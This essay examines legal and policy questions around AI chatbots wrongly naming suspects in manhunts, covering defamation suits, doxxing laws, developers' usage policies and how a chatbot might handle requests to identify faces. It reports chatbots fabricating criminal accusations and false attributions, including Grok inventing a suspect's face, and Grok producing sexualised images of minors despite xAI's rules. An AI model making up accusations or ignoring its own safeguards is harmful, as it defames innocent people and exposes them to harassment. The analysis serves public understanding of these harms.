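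### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot?

When Grok writes that Mallinson is a suspect, it's unclear whether the information comes from X's users or from xAI. The users who post rumours didn't write the chatbot's sentences. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

A developer could answer that a live-search chatbot passes on what other people have posted, as a search engine does. This argument is strongest if the chatbot quotes a post word for word with attribution, and weakest if it invents a conviction that appears in none of its sources.

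Many wrong names combine other people's information with an AI system's own additions. X users accused Mallinson before Grok did, but Grok also falsely attributed the accusation to CNN and the New York Times. A court could treat the accusation as other people's information and still decide that the false attribution was Grok's own contribution.

In *Bouck*, one court let a claim proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative AI tools can make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision came at an early stage and doesn't bind other courts. The ruling has implications for AI-generated advertising, so it is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a chatbot's answer about a suspect.

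The defamation suits may take a while to settle the matter. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) observes that many disputes over conversational AI don't depend on Section 230. When Google moved to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit, none of its three arguments was based on Section 230. Google also accepted, for that motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

### The AI suits so far

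Few people have sued over AI defamation. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy had counted nine such claims in US courts by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, 2026). The one most like a wrong identification in a manhunt is probably *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which the software allegedly merged documents about two people with similar names, though no crowd was involved.

| Plaintiff and defendant | What the AI allegedly claimed | Latest known position |
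| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host was accused of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general had sued a solar company | Apparently back in state court |
| Robby Starbuck v. Google | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Going ahead after a July 2026 ruling |
| Sergii Grybniak v. Google and X | A federal court had found a businessman responsible for fraud | Newly filed in June 2026 |
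| Two Munich publishers v. Google | The companies had links to scams | Temporary injunction against Google |

Grybniak's claim depends on the difference between an accusation and a court finding, which people in manhunts often miss. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, US regulators accused him of fraud, but no court found that he had committed it. Grok allegedly cited both the regulator and a federal court as its authority. A chatbot makes much the same mistake when it calls a person of interest "the shooter".

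Unlike many plaintiffs, Wolf River has evidence that readers acted on the false claim. Former customers said they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued the company. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that the company says it lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts as a result. A federal judge has since sent a case that appears to be this one back to Minnesota's courts, according to a summary on Reason's website.

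### Do warnings protect the company?

Walters lost partly because the person who read the false answer had reason to doubt it. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general when ChatGPT told him that Walters stood accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's users had received warnings about errors and that Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the answer. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), Riehl was using ChatGPT to summarise the legal complaint and could therefore check its answer against the document.

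Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court ruled against Walters for three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he couldn't show damages. The second reason would worry a private person like Mallinson most. The judge found no fault even under the ordinary negligence standard, so the claim would have failed even for someone who wasn't a public figure.

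The first reason is less of an obstacle in a manhunt. Someone who asks a chatbot who shot Charlie Kirk doesn't have a document that answers the question. They may also share a screenshot of the reply with thousands of people who never see the chatbot's warning.

A Munich court took a very different view of warnings in 2026, when it held that Google's AI Overviews were Google's own content. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams when people searched for the companies with the word "scam" (UTS, 2026). Google argued that users could check the answers. The court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to do that, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*.

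The layout of Google's AI Overviews helped persuade a Munich court to hold the company liable for defamation. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes one overview with sections on the "characteristics of the alleged fraud scheme" and on what readers could do about it. The software had combined several sources into an account that appeared in none of them. The ruling is preliminary, and Google disputes it, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

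The Munich court's point seems right for a suspect's name, because a user who could easily check who committed a crime wouldn't need to ask. The Walters ruling also has merit. AEI (2025), a think tank, argues that it encourages companies to warn users and work to reduce errors, while leaving newspapers that repeat a false answer open to lawsuits. But a warning costs the company almost nothing and doesn't help the person named.

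### What happens after someone complains

Warnings matter less in Starbuck's case, at least for now. Google AI allegedly produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted a minor and taken part in the Capitol riot. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his suit. She declined to consider Google's warnings because she had no evidence of which users saw them or how prominent they were.

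This tells us little about whether Starbuck will win, because at this stage a Delaware court decides only whether success is possible. Starbuck says Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was calling its software unreliable and relying on it at the same time. That's a good objection, because a chatbot that invents criminal convictions can also invent a number of users. But Adams had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour, and noted that Starbuck might have difficulty proving later that other people had received the statements.

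Starbuck's better argument is that Google knew about the problem. He complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024, then sent two letters that reached Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. All 22 statements came after the letters. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggested that continuing to publish falsehoods after such notice might amount to actual malice. Starbuck must still prove that the people responsible for the output knew of the problem, and the court hasn't seen exactly what his letters contained.

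The Munich publishers also sent Google a formal warning, and a search on 10 February 2026 still returned a similar answer.

A rule that makes companies liable only after a complaint makes sense when a chatbot repeats the same falsehood for months. But in a manhunt, most of the damage may occur before the accused person finds out. The rule would do little for someone like Mallinson unless companies could respond to complaints within minutes.

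### Laws on addresses and face databases

Posting somebody's real address isn't defamation if the post makes no false claim about them. Doxxing laws can cover such posts, but many depend on what the poster intended. An Illinois law that took effect in 2024, for example, lets people sue over the publication of their personal details if the publisher intended others to use the information to harm or harass them. Someone who posts an address during a manhunt can say they only wanted to help the police.

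Australia made doxxing a federal crime in 2024 under a different test, which is whether reasonable people would regard the publication as menacing or harassing. Under a test like that, claiming good intentions would not be enough to protect the user who posted the Marine sergeant's address with a note saying it was "definitely NOT" the defendant's.

European law also restricts the galleries that face search sites need. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. Smaller galleries should mean fewer false matches, but also fewer correct ones. The ban does not address false accusations that people have already posted, and sites based outside the EU may ignore it.

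EU data-protection law also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Martin Bernklau, whom Copilot falsely described as a child abuser, could invoke it as a German resident. But a language model is harder to correct than a database because it has no single entry about Bernklau to change.

### Accusers who are hard to sue

An anonymous account started the accusation against Mustapha Kharbouch. To identify and sue its owner, he would need X's records, and American courts don't automatically order companies to hand these over, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court required a plaintiff to produce enough evidence to survive a request for summary judgment. An innocent person with a good alibi could often do that. But the records might lead only to a throwaway email address or somebody in another country.

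Posts that start a rumour may also be the hardest to challenge. Someone who puts two photographs side by side and writes "looks like him to me" has given an opinion and shown readers what it is based on. The user who accused Kharbouch later made a similar defence, saying they had only written that he fitted the description. A question such as "shooter identified?" is also harder to call false than a direct accusation. Neither is automatically safe, since a court can consider how a reasonable reader would understand the post. A user who turns the question into "police have identified him" has made a plainly false statement, though the first post may have misled them.

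Nobody can sue over an invented face that resembles no real person and has no name attached. Once users called the face Steve Grove, real men with that name had a possible claim, but each would have to show that readers thought the post meant him. The gun-shop owner and the publisher could point to the abuse on their own pages, evidence that other Steve Groves probably lack.

Under US law, the dead generally can't be defamed. Sunil Tripathi had died a month before people accused him of the Boston bombing, so his family would have had trouble suing on his behalf.

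Many of the remaining cases are too expensive to pursue. Fuller points out that arguments over fault often require expensive exchanges of evidence, so even a defendant who wins can lose money. The person suing has to pay for this too. Suppose 5,000 people each post the same wrong name and together cause $500,000 of harm. If a court divided the damage equally, each would owe $100, far less than it would cost to find out who they are.

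## What should an AI assistant do when asked to identify a suspect?

Most people who spread a wrong name will never be sued, so it matters a great deal whether they get the name in the first place. They often get it, or try to, by uploading a picture to a chatbot and asking who it shows.

The person a chatbot names as a suspect has the most to lose from the answer but isn't in the conversation to dispute it. Michael Mallinson could have told Grok that he was in Toronto when Charlie Kirk died, but he didn't know anyone was asking. The user, by contrast, can argue, rephrase the question and try again.

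The chatbot also cannot reliably tell who is asking. "Who is this man?" could come from a victim's sister, a reporter, an off-duty detective or someone who wants to burn the man's house down. Users can explain who they are and why they are asking, but anyone can falsely claim to be a journalist.

Anthropic trains its Claude chatbots using *Claude's Constitution*, which asks Claude to consider people outside the conversation, much as a builder follows a client's wishes but keeps to the safety codes that protect the neighbours. The document also argues that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for any harm. That seems right about blame, but it doesn't protect an innocent person who has been misidentified.

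### A thousand requests for one name

A chatbot will give much the same answer to everyone who sends the same message, whereas a person can consider what they know about the friend who is asking for a name. Choosing the chatbot's reply therefore means choosing a policy for everyone who sends that message. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent it and looking for the best reply to the whole group.

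Anthropic gives the example of a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the answer is easy to find elsewhere, so Claude should probably answer. Claude should refuse some other requests even if only one user in a million would do harm. The wording of a request also matters because it suggests who is likely to be asking. Few reporters would write "give me his name so we can pay him a visit", so a chatbot can refuse that message without turning many reporters away.

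Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to name someone in a picture, it gives each of them a name, and 50 of them publish the name without checking it. If 31% of the names are right, as in the earlier example of a face search through 10 million people, about 35 of the 50 posts accuse an innocent person (50 × 0.69 = 34.5).

These inputs are invented, and the result changes a lot with them:

| Users who publish, out of 1,000 | Share of names that are right | Posts accusing an innocent person | Posts naming the right person |
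| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 31% | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 31% | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 82% | 9 | 41 |
| 50 | 98% | 1 | 49 |
| 200 | 82% | 36 | 164 |

The chatbot is much more accurate in the last row than in the first, but there are slightly more wrong accusations because four times as many people publish. This could happen if users trusted a better tool more.

If all 1,000 users upload the same picture, the chatbot may well give all of them the same name. If it does, there is a 69% chance that 50 posts accuse the same innocent person and a 31% chance that none do. The average number of false accusations is still 34.5, but 50 people who seem to have reached the same conclusion independently are far more convincing than one.

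The example also assumes a private conversation. When someone tags Grok on X, the reply is a public post. If Grok named someone in 1,000 such replies and was right 31% of the time, it would make 690 wrong accusations in public, even if no user repeated them. Many of those replies would have few readers, however.

Better accuracy reduces wrong accusations but doesn't stop attacks on people the chatbot identifies correctly. If one post in ten leads a stranger to threaten the person it names, fifty posts lead to five threats, whether 31% or 98% of the names are right. Threatening a murderer is less bad than threatening someone uninvolved, but a correctly identified person may be a witness or a suspect whom a jury later acquits, and their parents may live at the address people publish.

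Refusing may prevent fewer wrong accusations than the table suggests, because people can look elsewhere. If 30 of the 50 would go to a face search site and get an equally unreliable name, refusing prevents about 14 wrong accusations instead of 34 or 35.

Refusing also has a downside for the other 950 people. Suppose 30 of them are reporters or relatives who would check a name and use it well. At 31% accuracy, about nine would get the right name, which doesn't seem worth 34 false accusations. At 98%, about 29 would get it, and there would be one false accusation. Someone who cared only about false accusations could reasonably accept that, so the case for refusing to use a very accurate tool has to depend mostly on what happens to people it names correctly.

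### The developers' written rules

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI set for users as of November 2025. The terms varied widely in how strict and specific they were, and some left legitimate users unsure what they were allowed to do.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit building face-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them and using biometrics to identify people remotely in public places in real time. They also prohibit harassment, defamation, and collecting and distributing people's private information without permission. No clause specifically forbids asking who appears in a single photograph, though the general ban on compromising other people's privacy might cover it.

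OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, commits the company to "safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI". Read narrowly, this protects the user but not a man in an uploaded picture, since he isn't interacting with the AI. The blogger thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes a broader rule, "Protect people's privacy".

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more explicit about faces and forbids using face recognition to track people without their consent. It also forbids identifying, unmasking or locating people from anonymous activity to harass or harm them. This second ban depends on the user's purpose, which a chatbot can't observe. The policy exempts journalism that doesn't serve a forbidden purpose.

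In practice, that exemption doesn't help a reporter who has only a picture of someone's face. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for software developers, Claude refuses to name people in images. It also can't edit images, so nobody can use it to remove a mask from someone's face in a photo. Amazon's Nova models have a similar rule about naming people, according to AWS's *Image understanding limitations*.

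xAI's rules now carry the name SpaceXSI. In SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), the company aims to "maximize your control" while keeping use legal, responsible and safe. A site that tracks companies' terms lists a ban on stalking and doxxing among xAI's rules, in ConductAtlas' *Stalking Doxing and Phishing Prohibited*. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause against altering a real person's picture to show them in "an intimate or sexual context". That clause would not stop someone from asking Grok to remove an immigration agent's mask.

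### What the chatbots do

Developers can make a chatbot refuse to recognise faces. When OpenAI tested GPT-4V, an early model that could analyse pictures, it got the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people. The people pictured included celebrities, politicians and OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI chose to impose this limit. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that the technology could identify public figures, but that OpenAI was worried about laws requiring consent to use biometric data.

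Other developers' models behaved differently. In July 2025 the blog minimaxir (2025) tested six models on a street photograph of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named both correctly. A model from the French company Mistral recognised Zuckerberg but misidentified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, a former executive at his company. The model may have guessed the woman's identity from Zuckerberg's, which would be dangerous if a photograph showed a suspect with a bystander. These models are now old, and one photograph of a famous couple can't show how often newer ones would name a stranger.

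A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will follow it. In January 2026, Grok created sexualised images of minors, apparently violating xAI's own policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-004* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's personal information in sexual deepfakes. People usually have no chance to consent when others upload their pictures.

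Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its constitution intends. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* criticises the constitution for not committing the company to police harms such as privacy violations. Anthropic's usage policy does provide for monitoring and account suspension, but suspending an account after the user has published a name is too late to protect the person named.

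### The case for naming people

A rule against identifying anyone mostly restricts people who already have little power. Police in Florida can search about 40 million photographs for a stranger's face, but a chatbot will refuse to identify a police officer whom someone has filmed. When a government agent shoots somebody in the street, the public has a strong claim to know who did it. The agency already has the name but may prefer not to release it.

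Identifying someone can also save a life. A nurse may need to know who a confused patient without documents is, or a man may want to check whether a woman in the background of a news photograph is his missing sister. Reporters at a small newspaper may have only a few hours to work out whether a viral accusation is true. Clearing an innocent person sometimes requires identifying them too. After the Bondi Beach attack, fact-checkers could explain the doctored pictures of a bearded "gunman" only because somebody recognised the magazine writer in them.

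People who would benefit from an identification may also not be part of the conversation. If a chatbot refuses to identify a violent officer and he stays anonymous, the next person he hurts had no say in that refusal. Relatedly, Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

These are good reasons to help, but many of the tasks don't require a chatbot to name a stranger from his face. Reporters identified Jonathan Ross, the agent who shot Renee Good, from an official's remark and court records, and a chatbot could have helped them search those records. The face Grok invented helped nobody and may have contributed to the attacks on two men called Steve Grove. When a user wants to check an accusation, they already have a name, so the chatbot can look for an alibi or a police statement without proposing anyone new.

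The brother of a missing woman already knows her name and wants a chatbot to find out where she is. An abusive former husband could upload the same photograph and tell the same story, so an accurate answer may tell a violent man where she lives.

A supporter of naming people could reply that other clues aren't always available. Without that official's remark, Ross's name might have stayed secret much longer. Some officers also don't wear masks. With a clear photograph and a gallery that includes the officer, the best software would almost always be right, so the risk of naming an innocent person would be small.

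That reply is convincing about accuracy, but a general face search would identify a protester in the same photograph just as easily. A developer could restrict the gallery to public officials, which would stop the software from naming most private people. Any match for a man who had only dressed as an agent would then be wrong, so the search would also need a strict threshold and the ability to return no match. A tool this narrow, with a reporter checking each result, would be much easier to defend than a chatbot that identifies anyone for any user.

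### What to say instead of a name

By default, a chatbot open to the public should probably refuse to name a stranger from a picture but help with the rest of the problem.

By 16 December 2025, police had released footage of the Brown University gunman but had not named him. Suppose an X user gave a chatbot that footage and a photograph of Mustapha Kharbouch and asked whether they showed the same man.

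The chatbot could refuse. A refusal adds no accusation, and a rule without exceptions is harder to argue around. But a refusal leaves the user's suspicion in place and could even strengthen it, since many of Kharbouch's accusers already believed in a cover-up. The chatbot should at least explain that it gives the same answer about every face, so the user doesn't take the refusal as a hint.

The chatbot would have been more useful if it had reported only what the authorities had confirmed. It could have said that police had named nobody, given their description of the gunman, and linked to their statement, with its date and time. However, official information arrives late and can be wrong. Police had detained and released another man two days earlier, and Florida police wrongly arrested Robert Dillon.

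Such a rule also works badly when the suspect is an official. In Minneapolis, a chatbot that waited for the government to name Ross would have withheld his name even after newspapers had published it and explained how they found it. Letting the chatbot rely on well-documented reporting would fix this, but it would then have to judge which reports are good, and chatbots often fail at this.

The chatbot could also have explained why the identification was weak, starting with how many other people fitted the description. An open-minded user might then have dropped the idea.

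If the chatbot gives a long explanation, a user could crop out a phrase such as "his build is consistent with the footage" and post it as a finding. The chatbot should therefore begin with the conclusion, for example "Nothing here shows that these are the same man", and avoid listing points of resemblance. A long explanation could also contain factual errors that lead people to stop suspecting a guilty man.

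Weak evidence can still be worth reporting. John, the witness whose tip led police to the gunman, had only seen a man behaving oddly. If he had asked a chatbot whether this man was the killer, a fair answer would have been "probably not". If that answer had persuaded him to keep quiet, police would have lost his tip. A chatbot needs to distinguish between evidence too weak to publish and evidence too weak to give to police.

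A fourth way to help is to direct people to investigators. A chatbot could have helped John write down what he saw, where and when, and told him to keep any original pictures. It should ask users to report their observations rather than their own face matches. If all 1,000 people in the earlier example sent their chatbot's suggestion to a tip line, police would receive about 690 wrong names.

Some people also have good reason not to trust the police, especially if the suspect is an officer. After the Minneapolis shooting, the immigration agency didn't need a tip to identify its own agent. Someone with video of the shooting could have sent it to a prosecutor outside the agency, a lawyer or a newspaper.

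Developers could also give verified professionals more access than the public gets. OpenAI now requires its approval for law-enforcement uses and may grant exceptions to particular partners. An earlier version of its *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence work, in a clause that didn't mention the police. Anthropic has verification programmes for people who work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a developer could set up similar ones for reporters or missing-persons organisations. Microsoft was stricter in 2024 and banned US police from using its Azure OpenAI service to identify faces, according to Biometric Update.

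Verifying users' jobs could prevent most of the false accusations in the example. If 20 of the 1,000 users pass the checks, and only one of those 20 would publish a name without confirming it, the expected number of wrong accusations falls from 34.5 to 0.69. But verifying someone's job doesn't make them careful, as Dillon's arrest showed.

A company would also have to decide who counts as a reporter. Freelancers and people filming their own neighbourhoods could easily lose out to established outlets, although journalists at established outlets helped to spread Sunil Tripathi's name. A mistake by one of those journalists can do more harm than 34 posts by strangers.
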